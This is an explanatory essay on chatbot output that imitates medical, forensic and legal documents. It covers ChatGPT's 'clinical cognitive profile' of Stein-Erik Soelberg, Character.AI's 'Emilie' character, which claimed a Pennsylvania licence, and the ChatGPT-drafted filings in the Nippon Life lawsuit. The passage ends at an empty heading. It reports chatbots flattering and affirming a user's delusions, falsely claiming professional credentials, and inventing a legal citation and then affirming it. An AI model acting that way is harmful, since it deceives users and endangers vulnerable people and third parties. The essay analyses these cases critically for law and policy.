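# AI Output in the Form of Clinical, Legal and Forensic Documents: Why It Is Believed and What Can Be Done

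## What makes a professional document credible, and what a chatbot leaves out

Within seconds, a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude can give anyone text with the layout and wording of a medical diagnosis, a court filing, a sworn statement or a psychologist's assessment, although nobody has examined a patient or sworn an oath. People copy this text into letters, court papers and medical files, where others may act on it. Borrowed authority is the credibility a text gains from looking like a professional's document when it lacks the examination, oath, licence or method behind such documents. A text can have borrowed authority even if nothing in it is false.

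What the chatbot leaves out is easiest to see from the rules that professionals work under. The examples here are mostly American.

### What normally stands behind the document

A diagnosis or a psychological opinion rests on an examination. *Standard 9* (2014) of the American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to give an opinion on someone's psychological characteristics only after an examination adequate to support it, except in some record reviews and consultations. If they tried to examine the person and could not, they must document the attempt. The *Texas Administrative Code* applies nearly the same wording to licence holders, and also requires them to identify the limits of their certainty and include any significant reservations in the report.

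An affidavit is a written statement of facts, for use as evidence, that its maker swears or affirms to be true, usually before a notary or another official who can administer oaths. Under US federal law (*28 U.S. Code § 1746*), a written statement has the same force without the official if its maker signs and dates it and declares "under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct". Prosecutors can charge a false declaration of this kind as perjury, according to *Perjury Cases*, an archived page of the Department of Justice's criminal manual. When a party uses an affidavit to support or oppose a motion for summary judgment (a request to decide a case without a trial), *Rule 56* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires its maker to have personal knowledge of the facts and be competent to testify about them.

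The signed lines at the end of such a document are an attestation, in which a named person states that the contents are true or are their own opinion.

Court filings such as complaints and motions carry a weaker promise. Rule 11 of the same federal rules, as reproduced by EDRM (a trade body for electronic evidence), normally requires no oath, but whoever presents the paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose and that its legal claims have some basis in law. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02* puts the same duty on people who file in that state. The duty also applies to people without a lawyer. A federal court must strike an unsigned paper unless the filer promptly corrects it, and judges can sanction lawyers who break the rule. *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) calls Rule 11 the most prominent of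 the federal procedural rules used to sanction lawyers.

Experts face the strictest requirements. An expert report is a written opinion for a court by someone qualified in a field, who must explain its basis and may have to answer questions about it. Under *Rule 702* (2023) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party who calls the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. A judge may ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong. An expert who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion. Even so, judges seldom reject expert testimony, according to the committee that amended the rule in 2000, which pointed to cross-examination as the traditional way to attack shaky evidence.

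Professional guidelines also cover forensic assessments, which clinicians write for legal purposes. In *Methods and procedures*, the American Psychology-Law Society (AP-LS) asks practitioners to avoid relying on a single source, to corroborate important data where they can, and to disclose what they could not corroborate. In *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, the psychiatrist Hudon (2026) adds that the report should show a logical path from the data to the conclusion and state its limits clearly, including any lack of a personal examination.

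### Why readers go by the form

The person who receives the document sees almost none of this work. A judge or a head teacher does not sit in on the interview or check the scoring of a test. They read a document that belongs to a genre, a recognised type with its own layout, wording and purpose, such as a discharge note or an affidavit. Each genre also has a register, the style of language that people expect in that setting. "The patient denies alcohol use" is medical register, and few people talk that way anywhere else.

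Scholars of genre put less weight on a text's layout than on what people do with it. The rhetoric scholar Miller (2014), in *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)*, defines a genre as a typified response to a recurring situation. She came to this view through the environmental impact statements that a US law of 1969 requires for major federal projects. By 1975 agencies had produced 10,000 of them. The statements shared a label, a legal function and obvious similarities in form, but Miller concluded that they did not work as a genre, because their scientific, legal and administrative elements never fused into an action that readers could interpret. A chatbot's psychological assessment is a stranger case, because it has all of the form of a clinical document but is not part of any clinical act.

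Judging a document by its form was still sensible when the form was hard to produce. Someone who could write a convincing psychological assessment had usually trained for years and had a licence to lose. Economists call this costly signalling. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) explains that a text is informative when it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it signals. Generative AI narrows that difference. This also affects documents that people write unaided, because a reader who knows the tools exist can no longer infer training from the form of any document.

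Job applications offer some evidence that this happens. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how long applicants on an online work platform spent on each written proposal and how strong a signal the proposal carried. Before language models, proposals that took longer tended to carry a stronger signal, but among those written with the platform's AI tool, the ones that took longer tended to carry a weaker signal. The average signal was still higher than before for any given amount of time spent. Job applications are very different from court documents. More than three quarters of the earlier applications had taken under two minutes, so the AI tool had little work to replace. A forensic report takes training and many hours, so if anything AI reduces the effort more. Readers may also be slow to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly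 positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of AI to write them.

A chatbot's document leaves out more than evidence for the reader. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that writing a clinical note can force a doctor, particularly a trainee, to pull scattered information together and commit to an assessment. If a model writes the note, that thinking may never happen. In law, what a text is can depend on procedure, since words make a valid will or guilty plea only if people produce them in the required way. On that view, text formatted as an affidavit is not an affidavit until someone swears to it.

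### How a model fills every heading

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from a vast body of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. Documents of the same genre closely resemble each other, which makes them easy to imitate. A psychological assessment usually gives the reason for referral, background, observations, test results and a conclusion, in that order, with stock phrases under each heading. When a user asks for one, the model generates the headings, and each heading makes a certain kind of sentence likely to come next. After "Test results", the model is likely to generate a score, whether or not anyone gave a test.

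The result is usually called hallucination, which *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes as plausible language without enough grounding in the input, retrieved evidence or relevant knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces its persistence to the way developers train and grade models. Most tests penalise admitting uncertainty, so a model does better by guessing, like a student who never leaves an exam question blank. In a document with headings, the equivalent of leaving a question blank would be to write under "Test results" that there were no tests.

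Newer models hallucinate less, but omissions have fallen by a smaller proportion. In the evaluations that Hudon collects, GPT-4, a model from 2023, put at least one hallucination into 42% of clinical summaries and left something out of 47%. The later Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 2 of 100 summaries and left something out of 25. The two tests differed, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, and both models are now old. Hudon regards omission as arguably the more dangerous error in forensic work, because a report can leave out the one fact that contradicts it and still read as fluent and balanced.

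Those models were at least summarising clinical material. Someone who asks a chatbot to assess a former partner supplies only their own account of him, so the assessment would lack a foundation even if the model invented nothing.

### Forgery, false licences, unsigned assessments and signed AI text

Forgery puts a real person's name to words they never wrote. For example, a tenant might have a chatbot draft a letter about his anxiety, then add a real psychiatrist's letterhead and a copy of her signature from the internet. AI makes the letter easier to write, but this kind of deception is old, and a phone call to the psychiatrist exposes it.

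A chatbot can also claim to hold a licence. If a user asks a chatbot character whether it is a real psychologist, it might say yes and give a licence number. States restrict such claims when people make them. Oregon, for example, prohibits anyone without a licence from practising as a psychologist or representing themselves as one, according to the Oregon Board of Psychology's *Oregon Revised Statutes Chapter 675 (2023), Oregon Administrative Rules Chapter 858* (2025). The user can check this claim too, because licensing boards can confirm who holds a licence.

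An unsigned assessment is harder to deal with. One might be two pages titled "Psychological Assessment", with sections on history, presentation and conclusions, and no name at the end. The reader has no signature to disprove and perhaps no false statement to catch. The document's authority comes entirely from its headings, which lead the reader to infer wrongly that somebody interviewed the person being assessed and weighed the findings.

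Real professionals can also sign text that an AI system wrote. A psychologist might paste her interview notes into a chatbot, read the opinion it produces and sign it. Her name and licence are genuine, and she remains responsible for every line, but it is unclear whether she reached the opinion herself. Even before AI, a signature never settled that completely. Richmond observes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what signing means.

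Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour draw a comparison with the autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. President Obama authorised its use to sign legislation in 2011 while he was abroad. The White House relied on a 2005 legal opinion that a president may delegate the physical signing of a bill but not the decision to sign it. By the same reasoning, an expert could let a machine type a document but not make the judgements in it, although the signature would look the same if the machine had done both.

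### One text on its way out of the chat

In a hypothetical case, a woman is in a dispute over where her daughter will live. She tells a chatbot that the girl's father cancels visits, blames her for their arguments and once refused to speak to her for a week. She asks whether he is a narcissist, then asks for the answer as a professional assessment in neutral language.

Her prompt (the text she types) leaves out his version of events and the weekends when he did turn up, and the model has no way of getting either.

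The answer opens with a disclaimer that it is not a diagnosis and that only a qualified professional could make one, and it closes with advice to consult such a professional. The several paragraphs in between have headings and are written in clinical language. They turn her complaint that he cancels visits into "a pattern of inconsistent engagement with parental responsibilities", without attributing the claim to her.

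She copies everything from the title to the last conclusion, leaving out the disclaimer, the closing advice, the name of the product and her request for neutral language. She pastes the text into a word processor, adds a date and page numbers, and saves it as a PDF named "Assessment". The file now has the date of an assessment that never took place and no link to the conversation.

Her lawyer or the girl's school receives an attachment. To weigh it, the recipient would most need the prompt, which would show immediately that the document relies entirely on one side's account of a quarrel. If the recipient forwards the file, her covering email may be lost too. All this can happen without anyone lying, and she may well think she only tidied up a document.

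### The same claim in four versions

The assessment is one of several forms her claim could take. In each version below, all that has happened is that she described him to a chatbot.

| Version | Wording | What a reader would take someone to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | "From what you describe, he may have some narcissistic traits, but one side of the story isn't enough to tell." | Described him to a chatbot. |
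| Letter | "I am writing to express my concern about Mr D.'s narcissistic behaviour and its effect on his daughter." | Known him, thought the matter over, and put their own name to a view. |
| Assessment with headings | "Presentation: Mr D. displays grandiosity and limited empathy. Conclusion: findings are consistent with narcissistic personality disorder." | Interviewed or observed him, compared the findings with diagnostic criteria, considered other explanations, and formed a professional opinion. |
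| Sworn statement | "Mr D. suffers from narcissistic personality disorder", above a signed declaration under penalty of perjury. | Learned this at first hand, and accepted the risk of prosecution for lying about it. |

A hedge, a word or phrase that marks uncertainty, does not always make the reader more cautious. In the chat reply, "may" marks the claim as uncertain. "Consistent with" in the assessment is also a hedge, but in clinical language it reads like the result of a comparison that someone carried out, so it probably makes the document more convincing.

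Unlike the other documents, the sworn statement carries a real legal risk, because signing it exposes her to a charge of perjury. But perjury requires that she not believe what she swears, and by this point she may believe every word. The oath also does not give her knowledge she lacked. She can swear from personal knowledge that he cancelled four visits in March. By the standard of *Rule 56* she could not swear to the diagnosis, because she is not competent to testify about it, and neither the chatbot nor anyone else in the story has examined him.

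## Two psychiatric cases: ChatGPT's "cognitive profile" and Character.AI's "doctor"

Stein-Erik Soelberg wanted an assessment of himself, whereas the woman in the hypothetical case wanted one of her former partner. Soelberg, 56, had worked in the technology industry and lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. On 5 August 2025 police discovered that he had killed her and himself.

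In the months before, he had posted hours of videos in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT, so part of the chat history is public. The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) draws on nearly 23 hours of these videos and 72 pages of police reports. The newspaper did not have the complete chat log. Adams's estate, which is suing ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, says the company has declined to provide the full history (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, 2025).

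### What Soelberg asked for and what he received

Soelberg said in a video that he had asked ChatGPT for an assessment because he wanted an objective third party's opinion. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a statement by the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, describes it as a request for a clinical evaluation. Neither account gives his exact words or the date.

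ChatGPT produced a "clinical cognitive profile". The published excerpts show a "Delusion Risk Score" of "Near zero" and a conclusion, labelled "Final Line", containing the words "He believes he is being watched. He is." It also confirmed his belief that he was part of something bigger, and blamed any error on the examiners: "we tried to measure him with the wrong ruler".

The profile only partly resembles a psychiatric report. "Near zero" is not a point on any scale, and a psychiatrist would be unlikely to end a report with a remark about a ruler. But the profile discusses Soelberg in the third person, as a clinician would when writing for a colleague, and the word "we" suggests that a team had tried to measure him.

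In July, Soelberg suspected that the new packaging on a bottle of vodka was part of a plot to kill him, and he asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy. It replied as a friend might, in an ordinary chat message that began "Erik, you're not crazy. Your instincts are sharp". The profile presents much the same verdict in the form of a finding about a patient. His estate's lawyers call it a "fake medical report" that confirmed his delusions "with the air of a medical professional".

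Neither account mentions any use of the profile beyond the video. If it persuaded anyone, it persuaded the man who had asked for it, and he knew that a chatbot had written it. His case therefore differs from the hypothetical one, in which a school receives a PDF with no sign of where it came from. It is hard to say how much the clinical form added, because ChatGPT also repeatedly assured him in ordinary conversation that he was sane.

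ChatGPT also used technical language in chats unrelated to Soelberg's health. He uploaded a receipt from a Chinese restaurant and asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages. It agreed that the receipt needed "a full forensic-textual glyph analysis", then claimed to find references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. When his mother got angry that he had switched off their shared printer, ChatGPT called her response "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". "Aligned with" works here like "consistent with" in a clinical report. ChatGPT also told him to move the printer, watch how she reacted and "document the time, words, and intensity".

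### What a real delusion score would need

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. People are therefore poor judges of their own delusions, and a clinician can't determine whether they have one by asking them.

A score starts with an instrument, a fixed set of questions or observations with rules for turning the results into points. Researchers validate an instrument by using it on many people and comparing the results with clinicians' separate diagnoses. One example, used in research and clinics, is the Structured Interview for Psychosis-Risk Syndromes. (Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations.) A trained interviewer asks about experiences such as suspiciousness and grandiose ideas, and rates the severity of each. The accounts of Soelberg's profile include no questions or scoring rules. The model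 most likely added a score because profiles tend to have one, with a value that fit the rest of the conversation.

A score can be converted into a risk only with data from a comparison group. If psychiatrists examined 200 people with the same score and found delusions in six, that score would correspond to a risk of about 3%. There is no sign that "near zero" was based on any such group. It also isn't clear whether the figure referred to the chance that Soelberg already had delusions or that he would develop them.

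An examiner also notices things the person does not report. Many of Soelberg's prompts were incoherent, according to The Wall Street Journal. A psychiatrist would have treated that incoherence as a finding. ChatGPT's replies gave his ideas a structure they lacked, which made them look more reasonable than they were.

An examiner could have learned a great deal about Soelberg from other people. The police had records on him going back to 2018, including suicide attempts and public drunkenness, and in March 2025 someone had reported him for screaming in public. In December 2024 he had told an old school friend that he had a "connection to the divine". A week before the killing, a friend asked his mother how things were with him, and she answered "Not good at all". ChatGPT had only Soelberg's account, without the corroboration that forensic guidelines call for. When he told it about a drink-driving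 case from February 2025 and said the whole town was out to get him, it replied "This smells like a rigged setup".

He also seems to have switched on ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from one conversation into the next. If the profile drew on those details, then ChatGPT, which he treated as an objective third party, based it partly on conversations in which it had already agreed with him.

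The psychiatrist Keith Sakata reviewed Soelberg's social media accounts for the newspaper and saw common psychotic themes in the chats, including paranoia and persecution. Sakata had not examined Soelberg either, but he was commenting on the chats' contents, and the newspaper presented his comment that way.

### OpenAI's response and the two lawsuits

OpenAI said that it was deeply saddened, that it had contacted the Greenwich police, and that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT never suggested a mental health professional. Both statements could be true. In the public chats, the newspaper found that ChatGPT had suggested contacting the emergency services, but about his claim that he had been poisoned. When he accused his mother and a friend of hers of putting a drug in his car's air vents, ChatGPT's reply included "I believe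 you". Advice to call for help with a poisoning is sensible if the poisoning is real, but it does little to make someone question whether it happened.

When Adams's estate sued in December 2025, OpenAI did not address the merits of the allegations. It called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was still training ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. It had also begun routing sensitive conversations to safer models, according to Collins and colleagues.

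That suit, filed in a state court in San Francisco, also names Microsoft and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It was the first to connect a chatbot with a homicide. On 3 February, in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge grouped it with eleven other suits against OpenAI so that one court could manage them together, and paused all twelve until a judge was assigned to the group. The bank acting as Adams's executor had opposed the grouping.

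Soelberg's estate filed its own suit in federal court on 29 December 2025. Its lawyers cite the profile as a moment when ChatGPT could have referred him to a professional but instead told him he was sane. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case, arguing that the state suit covered the same issues. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he doubted the state case would resolve the federal one, because whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against Adams is a separate question from whether it encouraged Soelberg's suicide. Hagens Berman lists the federal case as active.

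Both decisions were procedural and left open whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. The estates will have to show that it did, and the public chats contain no specific conversation about Soelberg killing himself or his mother.

### How later versions answer psychotic prompts

Soelberg used GPT-4o. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in the month of the killing, partly to reduce ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users. Within two days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after complaints from people who had grown attached to it. Earlier changes with the same aim had not been enough, since some were made before Soelberg's conversations.

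*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* compared GPT-5, GPT-4o and the version of ChatGPT available without an account, using 158 prompts at the end of August 2025. Half the prompts contained psychotic symptoms, modelled on the structured interview described above, and the other half were ordinary controls. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had produced them.

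PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* describes a scale that rated replies from zero (completely appropriate) to two (completely inappropriate). Every version of ChatGPT did far worse on the psychotic prompts than on the controls. The headline figure for the free version matters because someone in a crisis may well not have a subscription.

Researchers at Columbia University tested several versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. According to Columbia Magazine, the chatbots responded appropriately about half the time, and the free versions failed most often. One prompt was written from the point of view of a woman convinced that a clone had replaced her husband. ChatGPT offered to help her "spot the clues" and plan how to expose him.

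So replacing GPT-4o did not remove the problem, at least at first. The models in the August 2025 test are now more than a year old, so the results are little evidence about the models of late 2026. Tests of this kind also leave out much of what happened to Soelberg. He talked to ChatGPT for months, and a rating of how appropriately a model answers a strange belief doesn't show what the model would write if the same person asked for a clinical profile.

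### Emilie and the Medical Practice Act

Character.AI is a platform with more than 20 million users a month, where users create characters for other people to talk to and a language model writes what the characters say. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, over a character called Emilie. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) sets out the allegations, which come from one of the department's investigators.

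The investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters. He chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if Emilie could carry one out to see whether medication might help, and Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

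Emilie then claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years and to be registered in the United Kingdom. The investigator asked whether Emilie was licensed in Pennsylvania. Emilie said yes, mentioned having worked in Philadelphia for a while, and gave the licence number PS306189, which is not valid for practising medicine in the state. By 17 April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

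Those interactions may have included few such claims. The investigator got the licence claim by asking directly, which most people who talk to a fictional psychiatrist may never do. But a careful patient would ask, so the false answer would mostly reach people who were trying to protect themselves.

The state's case relies on the Medical Practice Act, a decades-old Pennsylvania law, and not on any law about AI, as Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* points out. The Act allows only medical doctors to practise medicine, with some exceptions. Nobody else may purport to practise it or "hold forth" as authorised to do so, whether by using a title such as "physician" or otherwise. The state argues that Emilie did this by using the title of psychiatrist and by giving a false licence number.

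Under the Act, the state can bring such a case without showing that anyone was hurt. If the court finds that the company practised medicine unlawfully, it must order the company to stop. In the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the governor's office says it also wants a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

It is harder to show that the company did any of this. The Act regulates what a "person" does, and Emilie is not one, so the state argues that Character Technologies practised medicine through its AI system. The law firm Dechert notes that a user created Emilie, and the company could argue that the user chose to make the character a psychiatrist. That argument is weaker for the licence number, because the company's own model made it up during the conversation unless the user had written it into the character in advance.

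### Does a fiction label answer the charge?

The company's defence is that its characters are fictional and it labels them as such. This defence has some merit. An actor who plays a surgeon on television isn't practising medicine, and "You are her patient" reads like the start of a game. On this view, a user who sees the label and keeps talking to Emilie has agreed to play along, and a fictional psychiatrist who denied being one would spoil the story.

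But users can stop role-playing without leaving the chat. Someone who describes months of low mood and then asks whether the doctor is licensed in his state may well be asking in earnest. An actor who plays a surgeon would say no to a stranger who asked for medical help in the street, but Emilie stayed in character and added a licence number. The label and the character then contradict each other, and the user has to decide which to believe. The character's answer is more specific and responds directly to his question.

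The state's complaint does not mention the labels or describe what the investigator saw on the screen. The parts of the Act it quotes also don't say whether a notice elsewhere on the page can cancel a claim to hold a licence. A court could find that the labels make the claim harmless, or that claiming a licence is unlawful even with them. When Duane Morris wrote about the suit, no court had ruled on the allegations.

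### What California's AB 489 covers

A newer California law, AB 489, targets AI systems that pose as health professionals. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The state already barred people without a health licence from using certain titles, letters and phrases that imply they have one, such as "M.D." after a name. AB 489 makes those bans enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the same terms in its "advertising or functionality". It also prohibits any term, letter or phrase that indicates or implies that the system's care, advice, reports or assessments come from a licensed human. Each use counts as a separate violation.

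Emilie's answers would seem to fall under both parts of the law if a company offered the character in California. The title "Doctor of psychiatry" implies a medical licence, and the claim to have gone to medical school and worked in Philadelphia implies a human being. The word "functionality" extends the law beyond a company's advertisements to what its system generates in a conversation. Character Technologies could still argue that nobody takes a character labelled as fictional to imply anything about the real world.

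AB 489 is harder to apply to Soelberg's profile. The law mentions reports and assessments, so it covers documents as well as conversation, but it prohibits only wording that implies a licensed person is behind them. "Clinical" describes a kind of document, and "Delusion Risk Score" implies that there was a test, but neither phrase identifies who carried it out. The best argument for applying the law is that "we tried to measure him", in the final line, suggests a group of examiners. Even that doesn't specify that they were licensed, and Soelberg knew he was using ChatGPT.

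As worded, then, AB 489 would probably not have covered the profile even if it had been in force in 2025. It probably would have applied if ChatGPT had added "Prepared by a licensed clinical psychologist" at the bottom. Companies can therefore comply easily by stopping their models from producing signature blocks and professional titles, while leaving the rest of the document, including the score, unchanged.

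Copying widens this gap. Someone who received the profile as an attachment might take it for a psychologist's work because of its layout and clinical language, while AB 489 deals with particular terms, letters and phrases. A regulator would have to stretch the law's wording a long way to argue that a whole set of clinical headings amounts to a phrase that implies a licence.

### Regulating what a chatbot claims to be, or what it does

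Emilie claimed to be a psychiatrist, while ChatGPT, in the published parts of the profile, did something that psychiatrists do without claiming any profession. A law can address the claim or the activity, and there is a good case for addressing both.

The main argument for regulating claims about credentials is that they are easy to check, since a licence number is either valid or not. Patients rely on credentials because they usually can't judge the advice, so a false credential removes the main protection they have. A ban would also take little away from users, since Emilie could still talk about depression without claiming a Pennsylvania licence.

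Rules about what chatbots may do are much harder to write. Someone who has felt empty and tired for months may be glad to learn from a chatbot that these can be signs of depression, particularly if the next appointment is weeks away. A law that treats providing this information as practising medicine would take away something useful, and it would be hard to explain why a chatbot may not provide information found in any medical encyclopaedia.

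The counterargument is that the assessment itself can do the damage. Telling a man with delusions that his risk of delusion is near zero is dangerous whether or not the writer claims a degree. States license doctors because unqualified people can hurt patients by diagnosing and treating them, and the rules about titles support that purpose. If a law covers only titles, a company can add a disclaimer and keep producing the same assessments.

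Pennsylvania's Act already prohibits both practising medicine without a licence and claiming to have one. The complaint describes Emilie's offer of an assessment, but its specific legal claims are about the title and the licence number. The governor announced that the state also wants to stop companion bots from providing medical advice. If a court accepted that broader aim, it would have to decide where information ends and medical practice begins, and its decision could affect every chatbot that discusses symptoms.

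A narrower rule that applies only to outputs that normally require an examination, such as a diagnosis or a risk score for a particular person, might be easier to defend. ChatGPT could then explain what delusions are and how psychiatrists assess them, but it could not give Soelberg a score. The rule would still be hard to apply in some cases. A user might ask for a made-up case report for a novel or a training course, and the model can't always distinguish a fictional patient from a real one. A cautious reply such as "this sounds like it could be depression" also comes close to a diagnosis.

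The argument for such a rule is stronger when the document is about someone other than the user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously in California. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to create false clinical-style reports that portrayed her as psychologically defective, abusive and dangerous. He allegedly sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). The complaint calls them "lengthy, authoritative-seeming documents" and says that he could not have produced them in such numbers or so quickly without GPT-4o.

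AB 489 would probably not cover the reports if they named no doctor and claimed no licence. The narrower rule would cover them, because it would stop the model from writing a psychological assessment of a woman nobody had examined. She took no part in the conversations and had no chance to correct them, and the people who received the reports may not have known that a chatbot wrote them.

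## Court filings drafted by ChatGPT: the Nippon Life lawsuit

Unlike the people who received the reports in the Jane Doe case, a court can't throw away a motion. However weak the motion is, the clerk adds it to the docket (the numbered list of papers in a case), a judge has to deal with it, and the other side usually has to answer it. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI over dozens of court filings that it says ChatGPT wrote for a woman whose case was already over. The information here comes mainly from the insurer's complaint, Nippon Life (2026), and much of it is still unproven allegation.

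### A settled claim and a second opinion

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon Life through her employer, Nippon Express USA. In 2019 she claimed benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer paid for about two years, then decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued through lawyers in December 2022 and settled in January 2024. In return for a payment, she gave up every claim connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

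A year later she told her lawyer that the settlement might rest on errors or missing documents. He replied that it did not, that she had signed a release, and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her (manipulating her into doubting her own judgement). ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, because his reply invalidated her feelings and dismissed her perspective. Her lawyer was right about the law, and how his reply made her feel had no bearing on whether the release was binding.

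She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement. ChatGPT drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal court reopen a case for reasons such as misconduct or new evidence. The motion had an introduction, a statement of facts and a request for relief. It argued that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she learned some of the terms only afterwards. A judge could not tell from the motion alone whether the claim about the blank page came from her memory or from ChatGPT.

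The judge refused to reopen the case on 13 February 2025, about three weeks after she began representing herself. According to the order, her "second thoughts" about the settlement were "not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

### Counting the filings

By then, according to the complaint, she had also filed 21 motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements in the first case after the motion to reopen. The day before she lost, she started a second case against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life as a defendant. The complaint lists 44 motions, demands and similar papers in that case, plus 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact as beyond reasonable dispute.

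One document appears in both lists for the second case, so the total is 87, not counting the motion to reopen or the complaints she filed. Published counts are lower. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) gives 74, which matches the complaint's figures without the requests for judicial notice. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) gives at least 44 for both cases together, but that is the number of motions and similar papers in the second case alone.

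Nippon Life says ChatGPT drafted or helped to draft all of these filings. It infers this largely from their tone, layout and icons, which resemble ChatGPT's output. Dela Torre has been open about using ChatGPT, and in one filing she defended it as a tool for people who represent themselves.

### What a filing does before anyone believes it

In February 2025 Dela Torre subpoenaed Nippon Life, giving it five days to hand over records about its surveillance of her, although the case had been closed for a year. In July the insurer's lawyer asked for more time because he had been hurt in an accident. The court agreed, and Dela Torre then filed a motion demanding proof of his injuries. Nippon Life puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 for each of the 87 filings.

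None of this required anyone to find her arguments convincing. The rules oblige other people to respond to a filing, and that obligation comes from the act of filing much more than from how the document looks. Federal clerks may not refuse a paper merely because its form is wrong, so a handwritten plea would also have gone on the docket. ChatGPT probably let her file more, and faster. The complaint argues that someone with no legal training, who says her hands and elbows are injured, could not have kept up that pace without ChatGPT.

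A filing can also gain authority once it leaves the court. In April 2025 Dela Torre asked the court to take judicial notice of sanctions that regulators had supposedly imposed on Nippon Life, and the court declined. In July, according to the complaint, she told the American Arbitration Association that the court had granted the request and that misconduct was "now part of the judicial record". The accusation was in the record only because she had put it there. Federal courts' electronic systems print a case number and filing date at the top of each page, which someone outside the court could easily mistake for approval.

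Dela Torre herself is the person most likely to have been persuaded by ChatGPT's drafts. A finished motion, with a rule number and a request for relief, makes a hopeless claim look like something a court might grant. Human lawyers often disappoint people who bring such claims. In *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026), Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which supports legal aid for people on low incomes, says that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that".

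### A citation with every part in place

One of Dela Torre's filings cited "Carr v. Gateway, Inc., 944 F.Supp.2d 602, 609 (D.S.C. 2013)". To a lawyer, this means a 2013 decision by the federal trial court in South Carolina, printed in volume 944 of a series of law reports, starting at page 602, with the relevant passage on page 609. Legal citations follow such a fixed pattern that a language model can easily fill each position with something plausible.

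Nippon Life looked up the citation for *Carr v. Gateway* and found one decision about unpaid overtime and another about a failure to promote an employee. When it asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT's answer was that it knew the case, and it gave the same volume, page and year. Nippon Life concludes in its complaint that the case never happened.

That is not quite right, because Bayles found a real case of the same name. In that case, the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled in 2011 that the computer company Gateway could not force a customer to arbitrate a claim. Dela Torre's filing described a dispute over workplace benefits, in a different court and year. A citation that mixes real and invented details may be harder to catch than a wholly invented one, because a quick search for the name finds a case with a similar outcome.

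A false citation is easier to expose than the "Delusion Risk Score" in Soelberg's profile, because anyone with access to the law reports can look it up. Dela Torre's filings also had features that would make an experienced reader suspicious. According to Bayles, they had unusual fonts, and scales-of-justice emojis in their headers.

Courts have responded to invented citations in different ways. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) describes a Missouri appeal court that penalised a self-represented litigant $10,000 for a frivolous appeal containing invented cases, and a litigant in Michigan who had to pay $2,900. In January 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois reminded litigants that "Accuracy and honesty matter" but chose not to sanction a man it suspected of citing invented cases.

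Lawyers at large firms have made the same mistake, and invented references have appeared in expert evidence too. Brad Wendel, who teaches legal ethics at Cornell, told Bayles he worries that courts will start to excuse the error because even prominent firms make it.

### Suing the company behind the chatbot

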